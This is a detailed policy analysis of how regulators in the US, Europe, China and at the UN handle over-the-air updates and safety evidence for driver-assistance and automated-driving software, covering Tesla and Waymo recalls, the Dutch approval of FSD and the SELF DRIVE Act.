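Tesla apparently fixed a power steering problem with a software update more than a year before the public recall notice. Complaints about heavy steering fell after software release 2023.38.4, according to The EV Report, and the release number suggests that Tesla sent the update in 2023. Quartz (2026) dates the recall of about 376,000 cars to early 2025.

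### Whether the remedy works

Companies regularly report to NHTSA how many recalled vehicles have received the remedy. For wireless updates, the share is usually very high. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V718* (2026) shows that 27,177 of 27,185 cars were repaired in a 2024 recall for a delayed camera picture. An older recall covered 356,309 Teslas for a worn camera cable, which a mechanic has to inspect. NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 21V00D* (2026) shows that 305,941 of them, or 86%, had received the remedy about four years after the first owner letters.

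A recall's completion rate measures only the share of cars that received the update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars in the Autopilot recall, or 98.8%, received it, but the agency is still asking whether the update made drivers safer. Waymo updated 100% of the cars in its school bus recall, and they continued to pass school buses afterward.

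A company must describe its remedy to NHTSA, but the description can contain little detail. When asked how the new component in the rear camera recall differed from the old one, Tesla answered in effect that the new software contained the remedy and the old software did not. The lack of detail hardly matters for a camera, because anyone can shift into reverse and time how long the image takes to appear. To judge whether an update fixed a problem with drivers looking at their phones or cars misjudging school buses, the agency would need test results and the rate of failures before and after the update.

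For driver assistance, it would also need to wait, because a stricter warning that works well in its first week may work much less well by its tenth, once drivers are used to it.

### Fast repair or early release

Once a company knows about a fault and has a fix that works, sending it wirelessly is plainly better than requiring a workshop repair. Tesla fixed almost 219,000 rear cameras within weeks, without any workshop visits. In the cable recall, more than 50,000 owners were still driving unrepaired cars after about four years.

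Critics reply that the ease of fixing cars later encourages companies to release software before it is ready. If a workshop repair costs the manufacturer $100 a car, a recall of 218,868 cars costs about $22 million, enough to pay for a good deal of testing before release. A wireless repair costs very little per car, so the cost of a recall gives the company little reason to be careful, though lawsuits and bad publicity still do.

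Updates also spread new faults as fast as they spread repairs. In both the rear camera and school bus cases, an earlier update had created or exposed the defect.

The harm from a bad update depends mainly on how long it takes someone to notice. Suppose two million cars each drive 10 miles a day with the software on, and an update adds one death for every 100 million miles. The fleet covers 20 million miles a day, so the fault kills someone every five days on average. If the company sends out a fix over three days, the fault causes less than one death on average in that time. If nobody notices the fault for two months, it causes about 12. It might well go unnoticed that long, because the cars would have had about 13 deaths in those two months anyway at the average American rate, and each crash would at first look like an isolated event.

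The rear camera fault was easy to notice because the screen went blank. Waymo needed several weeks to identify the school bus fault, even though it monitors its fleet closely. A fault that slightly raises the risk at unlit junctions could take far longer to find. Fast updates are therefore a good reason to worry less about known faults, but they provide no evidence that a release was safe at launch.

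An urgent fix is also new software, so it can contain mistakes of its own. Waymo tested its school bus fix and then released it in stages over 12 days, which gave it time to stop if something went wrong. The same caution makes sense for every update, but NHTSA doesn't require it.

### Staff, workshops and planned guidance

This system relies on NHTSA to notice what companies miss or don't report. The agency's Tesla cases have moved slowly compared with the software.

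| Subject | Cars | Opened | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot and attention | 2.0 million | August 2021 | Recall after 28 months; remedy under review since April 2024 |
| Unexpected braking | 695,000 | 2022 | Closed after more than four years |
| Power steering | 376,000 | July 2023 | Recall in early 2025; closed after almost three years |
| Low visibility | 3.2 million | October 2024 | Engineering analysis after 17 months |
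| Moving a parked car by phone | 2.6 million | January 2025 | Closed after 15 months |
| Traffic violations | 2.9 million | October 2025 | No upgrade reported |

In 2025 NHTSA lost about a quarter of its staff through layoffs and resignation offers, according to press reports at the time, and the first layoffs reached the small office that deals with vehicle automation. The cuts can't fully explain the delays, because several of these cases were already slow before 2025. But with fewer engineers, the agency is less able to test remedies itself and will have to rely more on what manufacturers tell it.

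NHTSA scheduled a public workshop on recalls for 5 November 2026. According to Legal 500, the workshop aims to speed up recalls, explain risks better to owners and get a larger share of recalled vehicles repaired. Slow recalls, poorly explained risks and unrepaired vehicles are serious problems when the defect is in an airbag or fuel pump. For driving software, wireless updates already achieve high completion rates, and the harder problem is finding out whether the new version drives better.

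NHTSA has also been preparing voluntary guidance for automated driving to replace its 2017 document. When the agency announced a public docket for the guidance in July 2026, Holland & Knight listed the main subjects as emergency responders, safety management, remote assistance and what to do after a crash. By September, Holland & Knight expected the guidance to address over-the-air updates, among other subjects. The agency planned to report its progress at a workshop on 1 and 2 December, and does not appear to have published the guidance yet.

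The guidance may do little about the largest fleets. It would be voluntary, whereas countries that apply UN Regulation 156 require an audited process for software updates before they approve a vehicle. The guidance would also replace a document about automated driving systems, so it may not cover driver assistance systems like the ones Tesla updates in millions of privately owned cars.

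## Countries that require approval before sale, and how they treat updates

An authority that approves brakes or seats before sale can expect them to stay the same, but a manufacturer may want to replace approved driving software a month later.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that writes common vehicle rules adopted two closely related texts on automated driving, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. According to *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), on the law blog Inside Global Tech, they cover systems at Level 3 and above, so they don't apply to driver assistance such as Tesla's.

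Both texts require the manufacturer to run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, deciding when software is ready and acting on reports from the road. Auditors examine these procedures as well as the car. The manufacturer must also write a safety case and show that its test tools are credible, for instance by comparing simulated braking with braking on a track. After launch, it must monitor the cars and report safety problems to the authorities. Each car must also carry a recorder for safety data, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

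The system must be as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", according to the British law firm Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*. Neither text expresses this standard as a crash rate. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes a typical requirement from the draft, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance limits. According to minutes reproduced in the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests.

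A manufacturer therefore passes mainly by persuading an assessor. This makes the rules more flexible than the American brake standard, because the safety case has to cover the particular car's hazards, including ones that no rule-writer thought of. The authority can demand demonstrations, audits or more tests. Under a proposal for the official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a manufacturer whose car collided with something during testing would have to find the root cause. If the driving system had contributed, the manufacturer would have to show, before approval, that it had dealt with the problem.

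The weakness is that two competent assessors could read the same argument and disagree, with no measurement, such as a stopping distance, to settle the matter. The drafting is also unfinished. In September 2026, British officials listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no instructions for assessing them. In October, Japan asked for work on systems in which a single neural network handles everything from perception to steering, because assessors can't easily trace its decisions or reproduce its mistakes. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists both papers.

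### Which countries the two texts bind

Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members include the European countries and Japan. Countries that apply a regulation under this agreement accept approvals that other members grant under that regulation, so a manufacturer doesn't need a separate approval in each of those countries. Regulation 185 isn't in force yet. United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the member countries on 30 July 2026, and it becomes law after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month. Even after adoption, a country can give notice that it won't apply the regulation.

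The Global Technical Regulation belongs to a 1998 agreement, which the United States and China have also joined. It doesn't create mutual approvals, and each country decides through its own procedures whether to write all or part of the text into national law. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't, and points out that American standards have to be specific and objective, which a safety case is not. China's delegate, by contrast, said that the Chinese rules would build on the draft with "additional and more detailed provisions", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

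### Updates under UN Regulation 156

An older rule, UN Regulation 156, has governed software updates since 2021. Before a manufacturer can get a vehicle approved under it, an authority must certify the company's system for managing updates. The certificate lasts up to three years.

For each update, the manufacturer must record the car's software before and after the update, check which other systems depend on the changed part, and then decide whether the update affects anything the authority approved. If an update only changes the colour of the radio display, for example, the manufacturer can release it with a record of that decision. If the update changes the performance of an approved feature, the manufacturer must go back to the authority, which may extend the existing approval, ask for new tests or require a new approval.

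Approved software also carries an identification number, which the manufacturer changes when an update requires an extension of the approval or a new one. An inspector can read the number from the car and check it against the approval. If a wireless update fails to install, the car must be able to return to the old version or enter a safe state.

This procedure works better for changes the manufacturer intends than for side effects. Tesla, for example, apparently didn't know about its rear camera fault when it sent the update. A manufacturer in the same position under Regulation 156 might honestly record that the update didn't affect the approved camera. The duty to check dependent systems makes such an oversight less likely, and an auditor could later ask why the check missed the fault, but the authority wouldn't necessarily see the update beforehand.

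Learned driving software creates the opposite problem, because a strict authority could treat every retrained version as a change to the approved system. If each review took 30 days, repairs would be delayed too. In the earlier example of a fault that kills someone every five days, about six people would die during the wait. The same review requirement could save more lives than that if it blocked the faulty update before release.

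An authority could reduce delays by letting companies restore an earlier approved version, or switch off a feature, without waiting for approval. A new repair is harder to exempt because it can introduce new faults. The UN working group has put "system updates and thresholds" on its list of future work. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how a company manages its AI, including how it trains and checks new versions, partly so that authorities don't have to approve every model update.

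### What the Dutch authority tested

The RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on 10 April 2026. It relied on UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, and on Article 39 of the EU's approval law. Article 39 lets a country make an exception for technology that has no common European rules yet, according to heise online's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) reports more than 400 separate requirements.

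The assessment took over 18 months. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs by the authority itself and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, in heavy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe, checked how Tesla had collected the data, and had its own experts review Tesla's statistics.

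The mileage is small for judging rare events. Human drivers in the United States cause about one death per 146 million kilometres, roughly 80 times the distance in the Dutch data. Even if the test cars had driven all 1.8 million kilometres without a serious incident, that would show only that such incidents happen less than once every 600,000 kilometres, with 95% confidence. The approval therefore has to rest mainly on the track tests, the design and driver supervision.

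The RDW compared cars using the system with recent Teslas that didn't have it. Such a comparison depends heavily on who is driving. A test driver who knows that the software may fail is likely to watch it more closely than an owner in the third month of commuting with it, and drivers in the Volvo and Tesla experiments became less attentive with practice.

In April, RDW said that continuous strict monitoring of the driver made the system safer than other driver assistance systems, but by June it was calling the system only "at least as safe as" the others. RDW did not say in either statement that a Tesla with the system on is safer than an attentive person driving without it.

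### The terms, and what happens to later versions

Under the Dutch approval, drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road and be ready to take over at once. They remain legally responsible. The car monitors their eyes and whether their hands are available, warns them if they stop paying attention, and temporarily locks them out of the system if they persist.

The RDW also required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. By June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". At the American death rate, human drivers would cause an average of about 0.16 deaths over that distance, so the record is reassuring about frequent failures but provides almost no evidence about fatal ones. The record also depends on which incidents the authority considers relevant, and its statement doesn't define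 the term.

Tesla must check any significant software update with the RDW before sending it out, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* says that an authority tests every update. Reuters' account fits better with Regulation 156, which has the manufacturer first identify which updates affect an approved feature. Tesla's European software versions also differ from its American ones, and the RDW warns against comparing them, so releasing version 15 to American customers doesn't put it on Dutch roads.

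The RDW has already assessed and approved one substantial revision of the system, which included a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving. Tesla also strengthened driver monitoring and now lets drivers set the car to exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%, according to the Greek newspaper Τα Νέα's *Tesla* (2026).

The speed change matters a great deal in towns. Where the limit is 50 km/h, a 50% margin allows 75 km/h. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 38 metres to stop from 75 km/h, twice the distance it needs from 50 km/h. It needs about 22 metres from 55 km/h, the highest speed the new setting allows.

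### How the rest of Europe responded

Other EU countries can accept the Dutch approval without repeating the tests. The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD* reports that Slovenia did so. Finland's transport agency first asked how quickly drivers could retake control, how the car would overtake on Finnish roads in poor visibility, and how the speed setting worked, according to The Star's *Finland may approve Tesla's supervised self-driving software before EU vote* (2026). By late November, 12 EU countries allowed the system, including Finland and Italy.

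Sweden's transport administration advised the EU to vote against approving Tesla's FSD unless the company limited the speed setting. In July, the French transport minister refused to allow the system because it could drive at 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone if other traffic was going faster. Clubic's *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* reports that a Brussels pedestrian group found the system speeding on 55% of the 30 km/h stretches the group tested. France later allowed road trials, and its testing organisation UTAC began examining two of the cars itself. On 4 December, after Tesla made changes, the minister announced that France would vote in favour.

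An EU committee may vote on Tesla's driving system on 15 December. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) calculates that the 12 countries already using the system, plus Germany and France, would make 14 countries with 62.4% of the population, short of both thresholds. If the EU refuses, the national approvals become invalid after six months, according to *Danmark godkjenner Tesla-selvkjøring* in the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad.

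Under this arrangement, one authority's mistake can spread to a dozen countries that never tested the car. Manufacturers can also choose where to apply, and they can lobby regulators. Clubic's *Tesla met la pression sur les régulateurs européens* describes how Reuters reconstructed Tesla's lobbying campaign from hundreds of emails with seven European regulators. Tesla encouraged customers to write to the authorities, and a Norwegian road official complained about the effort of answering misled consumers.

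The EU vote partly makes up for this by giving sceptical countries a say. After the Dutch approved the system, France and Germany pressed for tighter limits, and Tesla agreed to them without a crash first showing they were needed. By contrast, NHTSA's Autopilot recall took 28 months.

### A death rate in Brussels, a careful driver in London

EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers vehicles that drive themselves completely. According to its preamble, tests alone are not enough for such complicated systems, so manufacturers must also document that the risk is not unreasonable. A note in the text adopted in 2022 suggests a figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours.

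This is roughly three times stricter than the American human death rate, assuming an average speed of 30 mph. Demonstrating it by driving, with 95% confidence, would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 34 years for a hundred test cars running day and night. The regulation doesn't require such a demonstration. It calls the figure indicative and lets manufacturers use another measure if they can justify it, so in practice the number is a target for the safety case.

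Britain's standard under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the "careful and competent" human driver. The phrase resembles the test for careless driving in British law, which is whether someone drove below the standard of a competent and careful driver. Courts have long applied that test to single manoeuvres.

A car that passes a stopped school bus can therefore fail the British standard, however few people its fleet injures. The standard also excludes from the comparison drunk and exhausted drivers, who make the human average easier to beat. But nobody keeps crash statistics for careful and competent drivers as a group, so an assessor can't simply compare two crash rates. Under the Act, a company must take responsibility for how an authorised car drives. The government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and giving the government misleading safety information can be a crime.

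### China after the Xiaomi crash

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three university students. According to Xiaomi, the car was travelling at 116 km/h with driver assistance on when it warned of an obstacle. The driver took over about a second later, and the car hit the barrier within the next few seconds at about 97 km/h.

Chinese regulators had tightened the rules on updates a month before the crash. A notice from the industry ministry and the market regulator required carmakers to file their over-the-air updates with the government, and barred them from using updates to conceal defects that called for a recall. In April the ministry summoned about 60 companies and told them to test driver assistance thoroughly before release and not to exaggerate what it could do. According to press reports at the time, the companies could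 no longer try out unfinished versions on customers' cars, and needed approval before sending out updates to these systems.

Mandatory standards followed more slowly. The ministry published a draft for driver assistance in September 2025 and issued the final standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. New vehicle types must comply from July 2027 and all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the driver doesn't respond to a Level 3 car's takeover request, the car must bring itself to a safe stop. It must be able to change lanes to do so, which may avoid leaving passengers stopped in front of fast traffic on an expressway.

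China requires approval before sale and also controls the updates companies send to cars afterwards. Under this system, officials can act quickly after a disaster, but outsiders have trouble judging how strictly the rules are applied because officials publish little about the updates they refuse.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorise many medical devices that use AI, such as software that finds signs of a stroke on a brain scan, before they can be sold. Since a change in the law in December 2022, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without applying again.

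In its guidance for AI devices, the FDA asks for three things in such a plan. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it expects to make. It sets out how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release it, with pass marks fixed beforehand. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one might affect another. A plan for the stroke software might allow retraining on images from a new scanner if the new version still finds at least 95% of strokes in a set of scans kept out of training. The company couldn't use the plan to make the software look for tumours, because the device has to keep its intended use.

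A driving authority could do much the same. It might allow a company to retrain its pedestrian detector if the new version performed at least as well as the old one on a large hidden set of recorded scenes, with separate results for children, wheelchair users and people at night. The new version would also have to pass simulated drives chosen at random, and the company would have to release it to a small part of the fleet first. The company would need to submit a new application to expand from dry streets to snow.

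Driving software differs in one respect: old recordings can't fully test an update. Developers can run two versions of scan-reading software on the same images and count the mistakes, but a car's decision changes what happens next. If the new version brakes earlier, the driver behind responds differently, and the old recording no longer shows what would have followed. The authority would have to rely on a simulator for much of the evidence. It would also need tests of features that the company didn't mean to change, like the one involved in Waymo's school bus fault.

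### Whether approval saves lives

About 53 people die on European roads each day, a figure Tesla has used in its campaign for approval. That is roughly 43 deaths a year per million people, compared with about 128 in the United States in 2022. Type approval can't be assumed to explain the difference, because Americans drive more and the countries differ in their roads, speeds, vehicles and enforcement. In the early 1970s, when American manufacturers already certified their own cars, the United States had fewer deaths per mile than France or West Germany. No study appears to have separated the effect of prior approval from the effects of these other factors.

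Approval can also fail. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests in Europe and the United States because their software detected the test and reduced emissions until it ended. Researchers helped expose the fraud by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. The RDW lists Ford's BlueCruise as having European approval, but its approval doesn't show whether the assessors asked how it handles stationary vehicles when travelling at high speed, the weakness that American investigators found after two fatal crashes.

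Tesla argues that delaying approval leads to more deaths. It says European drivers using its system had 4.1 times fewer crashes than when driving manually, over 100 million kilometres, but no independent body has audited the figure. Tesla also gave regulators a study that compared cars supervised by its engineers with cars driven by ordinary owners. The engineers' cars had covered too little distance to calculate a crash rate, so the study counted events such as horn use and hard braking. Seven road safety researchers examined the material for Reuters, and none found proof that the system saves lives.

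Even if the system works well, the delay so far has probably led to far fewer than 53 deaths a day. In Finland, cars equipped for the system make up about 0.24% of all passenger cars. If the share is the same across the EU and these cars are involved in a proportionate share of deaths, a system that halved their toll would have saved about 16 lives by being available everywhere from the day of the Dutch approval instead of after the December vote. If the system would instead have increased their toll by half, waiting has prevented about 16 deaths.

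The balance shifts as more cars are equipped. At 10% of all cars, the same eight months would involve about 660 deaths either way. The delay from a long review therefore does the least harm while a system is new and few people have it, which is also when the authority knows least about how it behaves.

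## American proposals to require evidence before launch

A bill before the U.S. Congress would make companies assemble evidence that an automated driving system is safe before they sell it. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 on 5 February. Unlike European law, the bill wouldn't require anyone to approve the evidence.

### What the SELF DRIVE Act would require

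The bill bars a manufacturer from selling an automated driving system, or a vehicle that has one, without first developing a safety case. The safety case has to support the manufacturer's conclusion that the system will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. Its contents include:

- the hardware and software, with the sensors and backups
- the operational design domain (ODD) and how the system drives within it
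- the hazard analyses and other engineering methods behind the design
- the system's safety performance, with the criteria the manufacturer used to judge it
- how the system anticipates and responds to a possible crash
- how the vehicle meets a list of driving competencies

The competencies include detecting pedestrians, responding to emergency vehicles and school buses, obeying traffic law, recognising the limits of the operational design domain (ODD) and, at Levels 4 and 5, safely reaching a minimal risk condition. The list covers faults that have already occurred on the road, as when Waymo's cars failed with school buses and Cruise's car failed while pulling over.

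The bill doesn't set a minimum level of safety. One company could aim to match the average driver and another to be ten times safer, and both could satisfy the bill by stating their criterion and giving evidence that they met it.

NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to write the requirement into a federal safety standard. A company would have to show its safety case to the agency only on request. NHTSA could ask before launch, but the bill doesn't require the company to announce a launch in advance.

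A safety case has some value even if nobody outside the company reads it before launch. Engineers have to write down the hazards and the evidence while they can still change the design. After a crash like Cruise's, NHTSA could check whether the engineers had considered a person trapped under the car.

The bill covers only Levels 3 to 5, so Tesla could keep updating Full Self-Driving (Supervised) without a safety case. After investigating the fatal crashes involving Ford BlueCruise, also a Level 2 system, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA write safety regulations for Level 2, according to the law firm Covington (2026). A company that wants to avoid the bill's requirements could sell its software as driver assistance and leave the driver responsible.

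### Which updates need a new safety case

The planned standard would require a safety case for "each ADS version", but the bill doesn't define a version. If every release counts as a version, a company that updates its software weekly would need 52 safety cases a year. Most could reuse nearly all of the previous week's argument, but engineers would still have to work out which parts the update affected.

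If only major releases require a new safety case, someone has to decide which releases are major. Waymo's school bus fault began with a routine update to its prediction software, which a company might easily have considered too small to require one.

A better definition would count any change that can affect how the car drives. For a small change, the company could add a short supplement to its safety case that lists the affected claims and the new test results.

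The bill also leaves unclear when a safety case is due for a software update. It bans selling a system or introducing it into interstate commerce without a safety case, but a company that sends new software to a car it has already sold could argue that it is doing neither. The planned standard would cover each version a manufacturer produces, but the bill doesn't explicitly require the safety case to be finished before customers' cars download the update.

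### The substitute text

Three days after Latta introduced the bill, Representative Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, put his name to a replacement, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026). The table shows the main differences.

| Subject | Introduced text | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| What the safety case must support | No unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury | The system "meets the need for motor vehicle safety" |
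| Checking software changes before release | Not mentioned | Optional part of the safety case |
| Monitoring cars in use | Not mentioned | Optional part of the safety case |
| Crashes that companies must report | Those involving a death, a hospital trip, an airbag, a tow or a vulnerable road user | Also those with a police report |
| Whether the car was outside its ODD | Not required in crash reports | Required |
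| Quarterly mileage reports | End after five years | NHTSA may add two years |
| State control of how vehicles operate | Protects traffic law, registration and other listed powers | Also protects powers unrelated to the driving system's design or performance |

The new wording in the first row may change little, because federal law already defines motor vehicle safety as protection against unreasonable risk. The optional parts matter more. The substitute describes procedures for tracking each update, assessing its effect on safety before release and returning to the old version if necessary. A company could leave these procedures out of its safety case, even though they are the ones most likely to catch a fault like Waymo's.

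Both texts would require companies to report their driverless mileage, which only Waymo now discloses voluntarily. But they would require only a national total each quarter, without the breakdown by place that IIHS wants.

### Objections and replies

Brooks (2026), who runs the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, testified against an earlier draft on 13 January. He objected that companies could launch without notifying the public or undergoing even a minimal federal safety evaluation. He compared the safety case to a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in".

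The comparison fairly describes an ordinary launch, although NHTSA could demand the safety case at any time. The agency could penalise a company that had no safety case or left out a required part. It would have more trouble acting against a company whose safety case was complete but unconvincing, because the bill gives it no explicit power to reject the manufacturer's conclusion.

Brooks also objected that the draft required less crash reporting than NHTSA already does and let companies hide details. He wanted companies to report incidents that don't involve a crash, such as the software switching itself off, so that regulators could find faults before someone is hurt. The bill as introduced would replace the existing crash-reporting order for automated driving systems, but would still require reports only of crashes.

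Brooks said that Level 2 driver-assistance systems had been implicated in significantly more deaths and injuries over the past decade than Levels 3 to 5 combined. There are far more Level 2 cars, so Level 2 isn't necessarily more dangerous per mile. But the bill would leave out the systems that most people encounter.

Another objection was that the draft didn't ban contract terms that require customers to take claims to private arbitration instead of court. A robotaxi passenger might agree to such a term when booking a ride, but it normally wouldn't apply to a pedestrian hit by the same car, who has signed nothing.

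Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked for more data on unexpected stops and how they affect emergency services (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). She cited a power cut in San Francisco that darkened traffic signals and left some Waymo cars blocking the road.

Latta replied that the proposed structure was the "most nimble and narrowly targeted" way to regulate the technology. Hillary Cain of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, argued that automated vehicles would reduce crashes and help older and disabled people travel. She wanted national standards to support the vehicles' "safe and immediate deployment".

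A single national rule would spare companies from meeting different design requirements in each state. That is a good reason to limit state powers once a federal agency examines the same risks. The argument is much weaker under this bill, because a company could gain protection from state sales bans by writing a document that no federal official has read.

### What states could still do

The bill would stop a state from banning the sale of an automated driving system whose manufacturer has developed a safety case. States also couldn't require their own crash reports. Brooks had warned that the draft threatened state control over traffic law, insurance, registration and inspections. The introduced text expressly protects all four and preserves lawsuits under common law.

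California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a human driver, testing without one and deploying cars to the public. A company that wants to charge for robotaxi rides also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. When the state began allowing driverless cars in 2018, it required a company applying for deployment to summarise its testing and certify that the results had convinced the company its cars were safe.

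The California permits therefore also rely heavily on the company's own judgment, but the state can refuse or suspend them. It suspended Cruise's within weeks of the dragging crash. Since July 2026, a 2024 law has also let police send the manufacturer a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The permits cover automated driving systems, so California's scheme doesn't cover driver assistance either.

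It is unclear whether the federal bill would override California's permits. California could argue that the permits control driving on its roads and that the bill protects only sales. A manufacturer could reply that refusing to let a robotaxi operate amounts to banning its sale. The substitute protects state powers over vehicle operation only if they are "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of the driving system, and a permit that depends on evidence of how well the system drives is related to its performance.

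### Where the bills stand

The SELF DRIVE Act has not become law. On 10 February, a panel of the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 12 to 11 to advance it. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had helped Latta write it, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no, though she expected the parties to agree eventually. Smart Cities Dive reports that she and Latta had tried to pass similar legislation in 2017, 2020 and 2021.

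Supporters hoped to attach the bill to a larger law that funds highways. Another House committee approved that law, the BUILD America 250 Act, on 22 May by 62 votes to 2. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, explain that it would require a safety case for automated trucks and buses but doesn't include the SELF DRIVE Act. (Their title is premature, since only the committee had passed it.)

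The truck provision sets a clearer goal than Latta's bill. A manufacturer would have to show that its vehicle performs at least as safely as one driven by a human. The bill gives the Department of Transportation two years to write the standard, and the department would have to decide which human drivers to use for comparison and how much evidence to require.

The highway bill never reached a vote of the full House. According to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms* (2026), Congress will probably extend the existing law again and leave the negotiations to the new Congress, which meets on 3 January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so Latta or someone else would have to reintroduce the SELF DRIVE Act. Democrats will control both houses, and their objections to the February text could lead to stronger reporting rules and more protection for state powers.

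### NHTSA's planned driving tests

NHTSA could require some evidence of driving skill without a new law. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned rule, "Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Performance Assessment" (2127-AM99). NHTSA would identify the driving competencies that need testing and find tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". It would also choose measures to predict safety for each competency and to track what happens on the road. Tracking road results could show whether cars that do well in a test have fewer crashes.

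NHTSA already investigates the competence of driving systems after launch. In May 2026, it opened an investigation of the robotaxi developer Avride after crashes in Texas. Covington quotes the agency's concern about how Avride's system changed lanes, responded to vehicles ahead and dealt with stationary objects that partly blocked its lane. A track test could check how a system deals with such objects. A parked van would stick out half a metre into the lane, and the car would have to stop or pass it with a fixed clearance at each of several speeds.

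The agenda scheduled the advance notice for October 2026. A Legal 500 round-up of NHTSA's autumn actions, dated 19 November, doesn't mention the notice, and the agency does not appear to have published it by early December. After the notice, NHTSA would still have to publish a proposal, take another round of comments, issue a final rule and give manufacturers time to comply. It issued its automatic braking standard in 2024 and may not enforce it until 2031.

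The Department of Transportation's September strategy for automated vehicles supports the planned tests but doesn't require them. Mondaq describes it as nonbinding guidance. The department also wants faster exemptions, fewer rules that assume a human driver, and foreign recognition of American self-certification. The department leaves the states' powers unchanged and adds that an automated vehicle's traffic violation may be evidence of a safety defect.

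In June, NHTSA withdrew a different plan, AV STEP, a voluntary programme for automated vehicles that the Biden administration had proposed in its last days. According to Covington, the agency noted that industry commenters predicted little participation, while safety advocates thought a voluntary programme wouldn't go far enough.

### Why a safety case fits badly into the 1966 Act

The 1966 act requires objective standards because manufacturers certify their own cars and have to know beforehand whether a car passes. In 1972, a federal appeals court sent an early air bag standard back to the agency because the standard didn't specify the test dummy precisely enough.

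Assessing a safety case takes judgment, and competent assessors can disagree, as they could under the UN rules. A manufacturer therefore can't know beforehand whether NHTSA would find its safety case convincing.

The SELF DRIVE Act would let NHTSA set "objective content requirements" for safety cases. An official can check objectively that a safety case contains a hazard analysis, but not that the analysis is good. Meeting the requirements that are easiest to enforce would therefore reveal little about safety. Some of the competencies in the bill are also hard to check objectively. For example, a driving system must respond "appropriately" to pedestrians, which NHTSA would have to turn into speeds and distances.

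NHTSA says it is designing its competency standards to meet the act's "strict objectivity requirements". Objective tests could catch a car that fails to stop for a school bus, but they can't cover every situation that a good hazard analysis might identify. A law could combine fixed tests that every car must pass with a separate permit for which officials judge the safety case. Congress would have to create the permit, as it did with exemptions from the existing standards.

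### Zoox asked first

The exemption process shows that NHTSA can judge evidence before a commercial launch. Amazon's Zoox builds a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. The company itself originally certified that the vehicle met federal standards, and NHTSA began investigating that certification in 2022. Just Auto reports that the agency ended the investigation in 2025 by granting an exemption, on condition that Zoox remove or cover any claim that the vehicle met all federal standards. That exemption didn't allow Zoox to charge for rides.

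Zoox applied for a commercial exemption in late summer 2025. NHTSA (2026) published the application in March, invited comments on its merits and on what conditions to impose, and received more than a hundred. Covington lists Mothers Against Drunk Driving and several disability groups among the supporters, and organised labour among the critics.

On 30 July, the agency exempted Zoox from parts of eight standards. To do so, it had to conclude that the company's vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that met all of them. The objectivity rule makes this kind of judgment about a whole vehicle difficult in an ordinary standard.

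Zoox's exemption allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year, according to Tolomia (2026), in *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels*. Under what NHTSA calls an enhanced oversight condition, the agency will issue operational authorisations and may expand them as Zoox's technology matures, so it can review the evidence between stages of the release.

However, the same software in a car with a steering wheel and pedals wouldn't have needed this review.

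### Tesla certified first

Tesla's Cybercab also lacks permanent manual controls, but Tesla didn't apply for an exemption. On 3 September 2026, the day the Department of Transportation released its strategy, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. It told NHTSA that they complied with every applicable standard. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the agency opened an inquiry the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles.

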